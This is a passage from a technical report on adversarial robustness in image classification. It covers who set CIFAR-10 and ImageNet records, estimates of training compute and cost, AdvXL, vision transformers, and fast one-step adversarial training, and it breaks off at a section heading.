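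Prach and Lampert start from the opposite assumption, that people are both accurate and robust on tasks like this, so a perfect robust classifier should exist. They expect robust accuracy to follow an S-shaped curve as data grows, flattening only as it nears 100%. The two positions are compatible because Prach and Lampert assume a much weaker attacker. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 amounts to a Euclidean distance of about 443 on the 0-to-255 scale, and they allow 36. A change that small, about a twelfth of the size, is much less likely to turn a horse into a dog.

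### Robust networks and human categories

Robust networks and people make the same mistakes on the deceptive images, which might suggest that the networks see much as people do. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this idea on four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two answers, and ten people judged each picture.

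Each classifier matched people's choices on the pictures designed around it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' scores are partly a result of the design, because when two classifiers disagree and a person has to pick one of their answers, the two must average 50%. One classifier could still have matched people nearly every time while the others did badly, but none did. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the four classifiers scored between 45% and 55%.

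Another 17 robust classifiers from RobustBench provide a fairer comparison, because Reznik and colleagues had not used them to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The classifiers' robust accuracy was not significantly related to how often they agreed with people.

These results are compatible with the Livermore study. Adversarial training controls how a network behaves very close to real photographs, where a robust network can make some of the same mistakes as people. The generated pictures lie further away, where training doesn't constrain how the network classifies them. Reznik and colleagues tested only ImageNet models trained with the 4/255 limit, so their results don't directly test the CIFAR-10 ceiling. They do weaken one explanation for it, that robust networks are approaching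 human vision and will therefore stop improving at the human level.

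## University-led records on CIFAR-10 since 2022

DeepMind lost the CIFAR-10 record in February 2023, and no company working alone has set it since. The groups that have raised it include universities working with company researchers, a government laboratory, and a university using Google's chips. At cloud prices, their final training runs would cost between about $13,000 and $63,000 each, which is a lot for a small research group but very little for an industrial lab. Companies also supplied an image generator, some of the researchers and some of the machines.

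### The record holders

The table lists the models that set records, plus a few that came close or are useful for comparison. The scores come from RobustBench, except in the last row. The compute figures are estimates for the final training run only, and the first three are very rough. Most come from multiplying the FLOPs of one forward pass by 27 and by the number of training images, counting an image each time it is used.

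| Year | Institutions | Network | Extra images | Robust accuracy | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MIT | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 44.04% | 2 × 10^18 |
| 2019 | Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and others | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 53.08% | 2 × 10^18 |
| 2019 | Stanford, UC Berkeley | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 59.53% | 3 × 10^18 |
| 2020 | DeepMind | WideResNet-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | 65.87% | 2 to 4 × 10^19 |
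| 2021 | DeepMind | WideResNet-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | 66.56% | 4 × 10^19 |
| 2021 | DeepMind | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 66.10% | 2 × 10^20 |
| 2022 | Michigan State, Sun Yat-sen | WideResNet-A4 | Outside photographs | 65.79% | About 4 × 10^19 |
| 2023 | Wuhan University, Sea AI Lab | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% | 2 × 10^20 |
| 2023 | Georgia Tech, Intel | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 71.07% | 2 × 10^20 |
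| 2024 | Lawrence Livermore | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| 2025 | Jinan University | ViT-L/2 | 50 million synthetic | 74.97% | 2.1 × 10^21 |

Universities held the record until October 2020, and DeepMind then held it for 28 months. By December 2023, the top two models both had university co-authors. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that month that the best performers often came from industrial labs, a description that fits 2021 much better than the years since.

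Compute per run rose about a thousandfold over the whole period, and scores broadly rose with it. But DeepMind's 66.10% and the 70.69% from Wuhan and Sea AI Lab came from the same network with the same amount of training, so the 4.6-point difference was not due to more compute.

### 1,200 networks at two universities

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), the first university group to come close to DeepMind's scores, worked on the network's design. For *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, they trained more than 1,200 networks at Michigan State University and Sun Yat-sen University in China. RobustBench lists their result as 65.79%, 0.08 points below DeepMind's 2020 score. The paper's abstract reports 63.7% with 500,000 outside photographs, so the RobustBench figure probably belongs to a later version of the network.

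A WideResNet consists of many copies of one small block of layers, which Huang and colleagues redesigned. They changed the order of its layers, split its filters into parallel groups, and chained some filters so that each could use the previous one's output. They also added a module that strengthens or weakens whole channels of the signal. The standard version of this module makes ordinary networks more accurate, but it made robust ones worse. The team suspected that it suppressed some channels too strongly, and it helped once they added a connection that bypasses it.

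Together, the changes to the block raised a large network's accuracy under a strong 40-step attack from 54.52% to 57.78%, with only about 1% more computation per image. Huang and colleagues also found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same FLOPs. They repeated each experiment with different random starting points, which the 320-model study did not do, so these gains are unlikely to be due to luck.

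The search's 1,200 runs would take about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOPs if the average network was the size of WideResNet-28-10 and trained for 100 epochs. That is more than the Livermore record run used, but the group could spread it over many short jobs, which is much easier for a university than getting hundreds of chips at once.

### Better images for the same training compute

Wang and colleagues used a training recipe much like DeepMind's but replaced the DDPM images with images from EDM, a model NVIDIA had released in 2022 with free weights. People could not tell the two sets of images apart, but EDM's had a lower FID.

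Their experiments separate the effect of the synthetic images from that of compute, because an epoch is always 50,000 images, however many synthetic ones are available. Each row below reports a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs.

| Synthetic images available | Robust accuracy at its best | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
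| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without synthetic images, the network lost nine points of robust accuracy late in training through robust overfitting, but 500,000 synthetic images prevented the loss. Increasing the number from one million to 50 million added only about a point, probably because a network this small could not learn much more in 400 epochs. Larger image sets improved the results when the team also used a larger network and trained it for longer.

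Image quality also mattered. Training with a million generated images gave a robust accuracy of 57.78% when each image was made in five refinement steps, and 63.35% when each was made in 20. Even the five-step images were better than none. Generating images for a specified class, instead of labelling them afterwards with a classifier, added another 0.9 points.

Some of this improvement required no extra computing time. In one test, the team kept an older diffusion model and changed only the numerical method that turns noise into an image. Robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.46%, and generating five million images still took a little under four hours.

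For its record-setting result, the team trained WideResNet-70-16 for 2,000 epochs, as DeepMind had done in 2021, but used half as many synthetic images. The recipes also differed in small ways. For example, Wang and colleagues slightly softened the training labels, which added about half a point in their tests on the smaller network. Better images probably still account for most of the 4.6-point gain.

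This record is weak evidence that universities can do without companies. Four of the six authors worked at Sea AI Lab, the research arm of the Singapore internet company Sea, and Zekai Wang of Wuhan University did the work as an intern there. The record is much better evidence that a huge budget is unnecessary, since the final run used eight A100 GPUs for two weeks.

### A vision transformer at 74.97%

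The highest published score comes from Jinan University in Guangzhou. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches (here 256 squares of 2 by 2 pixels) and passes information between all of them. Transformers already led RobustBench's ImageNet list, but the best one on the CIFAR-10 list had reached only 57.58%. Wu and colleagues suspected that transformers overfit small datasets, so they trained theirs on the 50 million images that Wang's group had published.

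Training on synthetic images greatly improved robustness. Under a 40-step PGD attack, a smaller transformer reached 56.9% accuracy when trained only on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 73.6% when trained only on synthetic images. The best mixture, with nine synthetic images for every photograph, reached 73.8%, so adding the original photographs to the synthetic images made almost no difference.

Wu and colleagues then tested longer training and a larger network separately. ViT-B/2 has 85 million weights and ViT-L/2 has 302 million. The last column of the table gives a rough comparison with WideResNets, based on a line through the Livermore group's 71.59% and 73.71% models.

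| Run | Training FLOPs | Robust accuracy | WideResNet at the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2, 2,000 epochs | 1.2 × 10^20 | 71.31% | 71.0% |
| ViT-B/2, 6,000 epochs | 3.5 × 10^20 | 72.52% | 72.2% |
| ViT-L/2, 2,000 epochs | 4.2 × 10^20 | 72.17% | 72.4% |
| ViT-L/2, 10,000 epochs | 2.1 × 10^21 | 74.97% | 74.1% |

Training the smaller network three times as long added 1.2 points. Switching to the larger network added 0.9 points and took slightly more compute. Training the larger network five times as long then added 2.8 points, so most of the total gain came from longer training. It isn't clear how much of that depended on the larger network, because the group did not train ViT-B/2 for 10,000 epochs.

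The last column suggests that the transformer contributed less than the paper's title implies. Wu and colleagues report a gain of 3.9 points over the previous record of 71.07%, but their run used about ten times as much compute. With equal compute, the transformers scored between 0.2 points below and 0.8 points above a well-proportioned WideResNet. This comparison may understate their advantage, because they were trained on fewer distinct images than the Livermore networks, and the images were slightly worse.

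Wu and colleagues also point out that ViT-L/2 has fewer weights than the Livermore network, which has 366 million. But ViT-L/2 needs about one and a half times the computation per image, because a transformer applies nearly all its weights to every patch, while a WideResNet applies most of its weights at only a few positions. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much computation robust training needs when comparing different types of network.

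The 74.97% score has not been scrutinised as a leaderboard entry would be. RobustBench's April 2026 list does not include the model, and one table in the paper gives the score as 74.94%. But the network is an ordinary adversarially trained classifier with no added defence, and AutoAttack has usually been reliable for such models. For the Livermore network and the two 2023 record holders, nobody has found an attack that lowers accuracy below the AutoAttack score.

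### What the final runs cost

The Jinan run is easy to price because Wu and colleagues give its speed. An epoch is 50,000 images and each training step uses 1,024, so the number of steps is

10,000 × 50,000 / 1,024 ≈ 488,000

At 3.18 steps a second, this takes about 43 hours. The machine was a TPU v4-256. The 256 refers to processor cores, and Google Cloud's *TPU v4* documentation shows that such a machine has 128 chips, so the run took about 5,460 chip-hours. The FLOPs estimate implies that the run used about 39% of the chips' peak speed, which is plausible for a large training run and suggests that the estimate is about right.

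The price per chip is less certain. In late 2022, Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU* page advertised the v4 as 2.2 times as fast as the v3 and about 1.4 times as fast per dollar. A v3 chip rented for $2.00 an hour, which implies about $3.14 for a v4. Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* lists one later chip below this figure, the v5e at $1.20, and one above it, the v5p at $4.20. At $3.14, the run would cost about $17,000.

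Wu and colleagues probably paid little or none of that, because they thank the TPU Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends chips to researchers for free. A university group therefore beat the Livermore score on Google's hardware without an industrial lab's budget.

Wang and colleagues' run of 2,000 epochs, at 9.93 minutes each on eight A100s, comes to 331 hours, or about 2,650 GPU-hours. Holori, a company that tracks cloud prices, lists four A100s at $20.28 an hour in April 2026 (*GCP a2-ultragpu-4g Price*). At that rate, the run would cost about $13,400. Generating the 50 million images would add around 440 GPU-hours, or $2,200, so leaving image generation out of the compute count makes only a modest difference.

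Estimating the price of the Livermore run requires assuming how efficiently the chips worked. An H100 GPU can perform about 495 trillion operations a second in the TF32 number format. At 30% of that speed, the run's 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs would take about 2,700 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues' A100s reached only about 14% of their peak speed, and at that percentage the Livermore run would take about 5,700 GPU-hours. Holori's *GCP a3-highgpu-4g Price* lists four H100s at $43.69 an hour in July 2026.

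| Final run | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 70.69% | 2,650 (A100) | $5.07 | $13,400 |
| Livermore, 73.71% | 2,700 to 5,700 (H100) | $10.92 | $29,000 to $63,000 |
| Jinan University, 74.97% | 5,460 (TPU v4) | About $3.14 | $17,000 |

These are on-demand prices, which are usually higher than the cost of long-term contracts or of running chips a laboratory already owns. They also come from different years, so the Jinan run's lower price doesn't prove that it was more efficient. Even if the estimates are off by a factor of two, none of the three final runs needed a budget only a large company has.

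### The search before the final run

Finding a good recipe can cost more than the record run. Livermore's whole study used over 10^22 FLOPs, about seven times as much as its record run. At the same GPU prices and speeds, the study would cost between $200,000 and $440,000. Few university groups could pay that, though much of the compute went towards fitting the scaling laws, which other groups can now use for free.

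The Jinan group's tests of label softening, loss settings and image mixtures took roughly 4,700 chip-hours, slightly less than its final run. All the transformer runs in its paper, including those for other benchmarks, total about 22,000 chip-hours, or $69,000. Wang and colleagues' standard 400-epoch test on the smaller network took about 92 GPU-hours. They report more than 40 such tests, which together would take about one and a half times as long as the record run. These totals leave out failed and unpublished runs, so the actual figures were higher.

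The newer groups avoided much of the search by starting from other people's work. Wang and colleagues built on Rade's version of DeepMind's code and on NVIDIA's generator. Bartoldson and colleagues then extended Wang's code, and the Jinan group used the images and copied most of Wang's settings. The cost of the latest run therefore doesn't include what the field spent on the earlier work that made it possible.

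### The leaderboard since 2024

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has not changed since the Livermore result. The Livermore network still led in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranked it first in June. In July, Bunzel noted that the most recent model anywhere on RobustBench dated from 2024. The leaderboard no longer shows the highest published score, which is 1.26 points above its top entry.

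Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel puts the best ordinary classifier at 99.50%, while the Livermore record network reaches 93.68%, which means it makes more than twelve times as many mistakes. The gap averages 12 points across all robust models, but falls to about 7.6 when Bunzel compares networks of the same or similar design. The rest comes from robustness researchers using older kinds of network.

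Robust models lose more clean accuracy on harder tasks, averaging 17.9 points on ImageNet and 29.5 on CIFAR-100, which has the same small images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. On CIFAR-10 the loss has shrunk over time, as the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024. The Jinan transformer reaches 95.76%, 3.7 points below the best ordinary classifier, which is a smaller gap than for any model Bunzel examined. Someone deciding whether to use a robust classifier might care more about this improvement than about the extra point of robust accuracy.

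### Limits or lost interest

The standstill seems to reflect lost interest more than a limit to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. If the method had reached its limit, larger runs should have stopped producing gains, but the largest published run gained slightly more than the Livermore trend would suggest. That trend implies another two or three points from ten times as much compute, which would bring the record to about 77%. Nobody has published a run that large, so no published result shows the trend failing at that scale.

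Money is also unlikely to hold back the largest companies. Ten times the Jinan run would cost around $170,000 at the estimated price, but an industrial lab would have little reason to spend that for a few more points on small images. DeepMind's last entry on the list dates from 2021. The Livermore study weakened the incentive further by showing that some attacked test images no longer match their labels, and by predicting that progress would become steadily more expensive.

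Cost is a more serious barrier for universities. Wu and colleagues warn that groups with fewer resources may not be able to do this work because it needs so much computing, and they ran some tests on smaller networks or for fewer epochs to save computation. A group without donated chips would have to spend tens of thousands of dollars to compete for first place, but could publish useful work for much less.

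Research on CIFAR-10 continues on that smaller scale. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), from a group in Taiwan with public funding and computing time, uses a diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal in addition to its images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests an add-on for existing networks on ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10. On ResNet-18, the add-on raised accuracy by 5 points under a set of standard attacks weaker than AutoAttack. Methods like these might also improve a record-sized network, but gains on small networks often shrink when the network and the training set grow, and testing this would require someone to pay for a large training run.

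## Adversarial training on ImageNet with web-scale data

ImageNet is closer to ordinary use than CIFAR-10. Its standard version has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks usually receive at 224 by 224 pixels. The web holds billions more pictures of similar things. In 2024 a university group trained on over a billion web images and raised the best robust accuracy from 59.6% to 71.0%, using about twelve times the compute of the previous best run. The CIFAR-10 scaling studies would have suggested a gain of two or three points.

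### The best models of 2023

Before that run, progress on ImageNet came from better recipes and moderately larger networks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein of the University of Tübingen started with ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network with 29 million weights. It reached 37.1% after 50 epochs of training against a two-step attack. They then made one change at a time.

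They first rebuilt ConvNeXt's stem, the layers that receive the picture, using two layers of small overlapping filters instead of cutting the picture into separate squares of 4 by 4 pixels. This raised accuracy by only half a percentage point under the usual attack, but from 28.9% to 40.2% under an attack limited by Euclidean distance, which was not used in training.

Starting from a network already trained on the unaltered photographs added 4.6 points. It also let the team distort and mix the training images much more heavily without the training failing, which added another 5.3. Training for 300 epochs instead of 50 added 2.0, less than half the gain from either of the first two changes, which needed less computing power. A third attack step brought the total to 50.2%, compared with 48.9% for an earlier network with 104 million weights.

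The highest scores of 2023 came from larger networks. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained the highest-scoring one, Swin-L, a transformer that mostly passes information between neighbouring patches.

| Network | Group | Weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, new stem | Singh and colleagues | 29 million | 50.2% |
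| ConvNeXt-B, new stem | Singh and colleagues | 89 million | 56.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, new stem | Singh and colleagues | 198 million | 57.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Liu and colleagues | 198 million | 58.5% |
| Swin-L | Liu and colleagues | 197 million | 59.6% |

A company's involvement did not guarantee a good score. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report 47.42% for Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L, in *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit led by Alibaba. Liu and colleagues got 56.16% from the same network, also with 300 epochs. Alibaba's Yuefeng Chen worked on both projects, so the comparison is better evidence of how much the training recipe matters than of a difference between companies and universities.

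### Small pictures first, full-size pictures last

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (CVPR 2024), Wang, Li and colleagues wanted to train on far more images than anyone had used before. All four authors worked at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Their method, AdvXL, does most of the training in a form that needs less compute and saves the more compute-intensive form for a short final stage.

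The first stage of training uses shrunken pictures. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches splits a 224-pixel picture into 14 × 14 = 196 patches but a 112-pixel one into 49, so each smaller picture takes about a quarter of the computation. The attack in this stage has only one or two steps. The network then trains briefly on full-size pictures against a three-step attack.

The Santa Cruz team tested each shortcut on ViT-B/16, a medium-sized transformer, and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack. Training on full-size images throughout gave 54.5%. Shrinking the images in the first stage gave 52.5%, while randomly hiding three quarters of each image's patches, which saves as much computation, gave 46.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage halved the compute and left the final score at 52.5%.

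The short final stage is essential, since without it the network trained on small pictures reached only 39.3%. The stage took about 60% as much compute as the first one, and spending the same compute on more low-compute training gave much worse results. Mądry and colleagues had found that training against a single large step gave no resistance to PGD, but here a brief period of stronger training was enough.

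Web pictures come with captions instead of class labels, so the team borrowed a method from CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures to text. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers and another does the same for each caption. If s(i, j) is the similarity between picture i and caption j, the loss for picture i is

−log[ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The full loss also includes the same term with pictures and captions swapped. The attacker alters the picture to make its own caption look like a poor match, and the picture network learns to find the right caption anyway. The text network was already trained and stays fixed, which keeps its cost low.

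### Model, data and schedule

The team then varied the size of the network, the dataset and the number of images seen in the first stage. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection of about 13 million labelled photographs. LAION-400M has 400 million captioned web pictures, and DataComp-1B has 1.3 billion, filtered from a pool of 12.8 billion. The team calculated the figures in the compute column.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images seen in first stage | Compute (10^19 operations) | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
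|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 5.7 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 68.2% |

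On ImageNet's own photographs, larger networks soon stopped helping much. Going from ViT-B to ViT-H took eleven times the compute and added 2.4 points, almost all from the first increase in size. Expressed as a power law, the gain has an exponent of about 0.02, close to the 0.01 that Debenedetti and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

Drawing the same number of training images from a more varied collection added 1.4 points to ViT-L with no extra compute. Tripling the number of images seen added another 2.2. The larger network, ViT-H, beat ViT-L by only 0.2 points on the small dataset but by 2.2 on ImageNet-21K.

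The biggest jump, from 60.5% to 68.2%, has no single cause. The network is the same, but the new dataset is a hundred times larger, training processed more than six times as many images, and captions replaced the labels. The run on DataComp-1B showed no sign of levelling off.

More data also changed which kind of network worked best. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points on ImageNet alone, but with LAION-400M the larger ConvNeXt-L trailed ViT-L by 3.7 points. Choosing a design from the small experiments would therefore have led to the weaker one for the large run.

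### The record run and who supplied the computers

The team trained ViT-g/14, which has one billion weights, on 5.12 billion image samples from DataComp-1B, or about four passes through the collection. These images were 84 pixels wide, and two short training stages at 224 and 336 pixels followed. The network reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above Swin-L, and its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 78.9% for Swin-L. Robust accuracy also rose by about 13 points against two kinds of attack that training had not covered.

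Counted the way Livermore counts, the AdvXL run took about 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, twice as many as Livermore's record run on much smaller pictures. The AdvXL team's own figure is lower, at 6.3 × 10^20 operations, because it leaves out the backward passes and treats a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Its figure for ConvNeXt-B, 2.4 × 10^19, shows the method. It equals 384 million images times 15.4 billion operations times four, with one forward pass for each of three attack steps and one for the final update. By either count, the AdvXL run used twelve times as much compute as the earlier Swin-L run.

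At the speed and estimated price of the Jinan run on CIFAR-10, this training would cost about $24,000. The real figure was probably higher, because the Santa Cruz team mentions thousands of TPU- or GPU-days for training at this scale, and a thousand days on one TPU v4 chip would cost about $75,000. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and two Google programmes for researchers supported the computing, and Open Philanthropy gave money.

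The team estimates that training on the same number of images without the two-stage method would have taken about twenty times the compute, which would cost nearly half a million dollars even at the lower price. A university group could do the run because it had found a way to train with less compute and because others supplied the machines.

### How the gain compares with CIFAR-10

The power law from the 320-model study predicts that twelve times the compute would multiply robust accuracy by 1.025, raising it from 59.6% to 61.1%. Livermore's formula predicts a gain of about 2.6 points for the same increase, starting from Livermore's own record, and AdvXL gained more than four times that amount.

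Some of the difference comes from the starting point. In Livermore's formula, twelve times the compute closes about a quarter of the gap to the ceiling. From 59.6%, with a ceiling between 84% and 90%, that would be a gain of six to eight points. This is only a rough guide because the constants come from another dataset, but it suggests that a model with more room to improve would have gained a good deal anyway.

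DeepMind made a similar jump on CIFAR-10 in 2021, gaining nine points by combining new images with at most ten times the training. ImageNet in 2024 looks much like CIFAR-10 in 2021, and later CIFAR-10 results give some reason to expect smaller gains from the next increase in scale.

The new data still matters, and it seems to help most when it is used in adversarial training. Singh and colleagues found no further benefit from starting with a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K in the ordinary way, and Liu and colleagues found that such a start did about as well as training from scratch. The extra pictures did help AdvXL, which attacked them during training. Real web pictures also show things that a generator trained on ImageNet had no examples of. DeepMind had gained only 0.9 points from five million synthetic ImageNet pictures. But AdvXL used no synthetic images, so its results can't show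 how much depends on the pictures being real.

The smaller ε probably helps too. Singh and colleagues tested one ConvNeXt-B at several limits and measured robust accuracy of 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. When the limit is small, most correct answers stay correct under attack, so higher clean accuracy also raises robust accuracy. Swin-L kept about 76% of its correct answers under attack. If AdvXL's network had kept the same share, its higher clean accuracy alone would have added 3.8 points of robust accuracy, a third of the gain. The same improvement in clean accuracy would add less at 8/255.

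Image size may also account for a point or two of AdvXL's lead over Swin-L. AdvXL's last training stage used 336-pixel images, while Swin-L had trained at 224. Larger images give the attacker more pixels to change, but in the Tübingen tests they helped the network more. Testing ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels instead of 224 raised its score from 57.7% to 59.4%.

### Scale without adversarial training

A larger network or dataset might make a model more robust even without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this on 36 existing vision models, trained in the ordinary way on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The ETH Zurich group measured attack success rate, here the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after they are altered. On average, a tenfold increase in training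 data was associated with a 3.2 percentage point lower attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in the number of weights with a 13.4 point lower rate.

These two figures overlap because larger models usually have more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, having ten times as many weights was still associated with a fall of 12.5 points, but having ten times as much data was associated with a fall of only 0.5. The models also differed in design, training method and data quality, so one cannot infer from these numbers what would happen if a developer changed one factor alone. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse.

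The alterations were random changes in colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the picture, changes involving added objects, blur and other image damage, and artistic versions of the same objects. They had no size limit, and many were easy to see. But the testers didn't search for the change that would fool a particular model, whereas AutoAttack does, mostly by following the model's gradients.

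The tests give very different results for an ordinary ResNet-50, which kept about half of its correct answers in the ETH study but has 0.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 on Croce and colleagues' leaderboard. Adversarially trained classifiers can even do worse than ordinary ones when images are corrupted in other ways. In a leaderboard example with CIFAR-10 pictures covered in heavy fog, an ordinary classifier got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. So the roughly 15% of correct answers that AdvXL's network loses under AutoAttack can't be compared with DINOv2-G's 10.3%.

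The weak effect of data in the ETH study therefore doesn't contradict AdvXL, which combined more data with adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues note that someone still has to test whether their trends hold for gradient-based attacks. Ordinary models may show little trend under these attacks at the usual perturbation limits, since their accuracy is close to zero at any size.

### Vision-language models and the present record

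The most direct continuation of AdvXL was *Double Visual Defense*, from Santa Cruz and Livermore. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style model, ΔCLIP, against attacks from the start, again on DataComp-1B. Earlier groups had taken a finished CLIP model and trained it briefly against attacks on ImageNet. ΔCLIP reached 60.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 when matching ImageNet pictures to class names, without having trained on ImageNet's labels. The best earlier model reached 42.5%, even though it had trained on ImageNet.

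The advantage was much larger on some other datasets. On photographs of car models, ΔCLIP scored 88.0% under attack and the next best model 12.7%. But on satellite pictures ΔCLIP fell to 5.0%, below three of the four earlier robust models. The team tested 1,000 pictures per dataset with two of AutoAttack's component attacks, so the 60.0% isn't comparable with AdvXL's 71.0%. Some of ΔCLIP's lead came from using a larger network and bigger pictures than the other models.

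The same robust vision network, ΔCLIP, can protect a chatbot that answers questions about pictures. The open model LLaVA scored 59.6% on a standard question set under attack at 4/255 when it used ΔCLIP, against about 31% with the earlier robust networks. Training the whole chatbot against attacks as well raised this to 64.9%. Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512, a machine with 256 chips. That comes to about $135,000 at the price estimated earlier, more than any of the final CIFAR-10 runs cost.

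Work since then has mostly adapted existing models, using less computing power. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) found that brief adversarial training of CLIP on captioned web pictures beat the same kind of training on a slightly larger set of labelled pictures. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) found that larger CLIP networks were more robust after adversarial training on ImageNet. Both results point in the same direction as AdvXL's, but the two papers mainly used a perturbation limit of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit.

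AdvXL's 71.0% appears to be the highest published score on the standard ImageNet test. Croce and colleagues maintain a collection of downloadable models that doesn't include AdvXL, and its top entry is another Swin-L, at 59.68%. That omission may be why the result has had less influence than such a high score would suggest. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), posted months after AdvXL, still called the 2023 Swin-L work the state of the art, and the November 2026 experiments in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* relied partly on networks from that same generation. Researchers who need a robust vision component for a larger system have been quicker to adopt AdvXL. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared several robust networks for that purpose and chose AdvXL's two largest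 because they had kept much of CLIP's ability to recognise things outside ImageNet's classes.

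## Gains that need little extra compute

AdvXL reduced the compute needed for the first stage of its training by using attacks of only one or two steps. Since 2019, other researchers have tried to train networks entirely this way. Their methods have made robust training much faster but have not set robustness records. At the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, better network designs and loss functions have added a few tenths of a point. Two add-on defences had larger reported gains, but these disappeared when testers designed attacks for those defences.

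### Fewer attack steps

Most of the compute in adversarial training goes into making the adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) avoided nearly all of that work by getting two gradients from one backward pass. Ordinary training already uses a backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss for each weight. Extending that pass to the input also gives the gradient for the pixels, so one pass can update both the weights and the attack. A single update makes a weak attack, so the team trained on each batch eight times in a row and cut the number of epochs by a factor of eight.

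Training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 this way took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Training on ImageNet took two days on four P100 GPUs. One earlier group had used 53 P100s and another had used 128 V100s, which Shafahi and colleagues considered far beyond the reach of most organisations.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to the single large step that Mądry and colleagues had found useless, but started it from a random change to the image. They found that the starting point and the step size both mattered a great deal.

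| Starting change | Step size | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 0.00% |

When training starts from the unaltered image, a step of 8 changes nearly every pixel value by exactly 8, the maximum allowed. The network then trains only on changes of that size and can learn to resist them without resisting smaller ones. Starting from a random change and taking a step of 10 lets training cover the whole range. For example, a pixel value that starts 5 below its original level can end 5 above it. A step of 16 pushes every value to the limit wherever it started, so the network again trains only on changes of the maximum size.

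Wong and colleagues used a one-step attack to train a network to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes on one consumer GPU. The original recipe of Mądry and colleagues took about 80 hours on the same hardware. Most of the saving came from a small network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With these same changes, training with seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack itself made training about 2.8 times faster. PGD training reached a higher accuracy, 50.69%, when given 69 minutes.

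Stronger tests slightly lowered the scores of both free and fast training. On RobustBench, free training has a robust accuracy of 41.47% and fast training 43.21%, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Fast training scored less than a percentage point below that network while using far less compute and a much smaller network than the other two.

### Why one-step training can collapse

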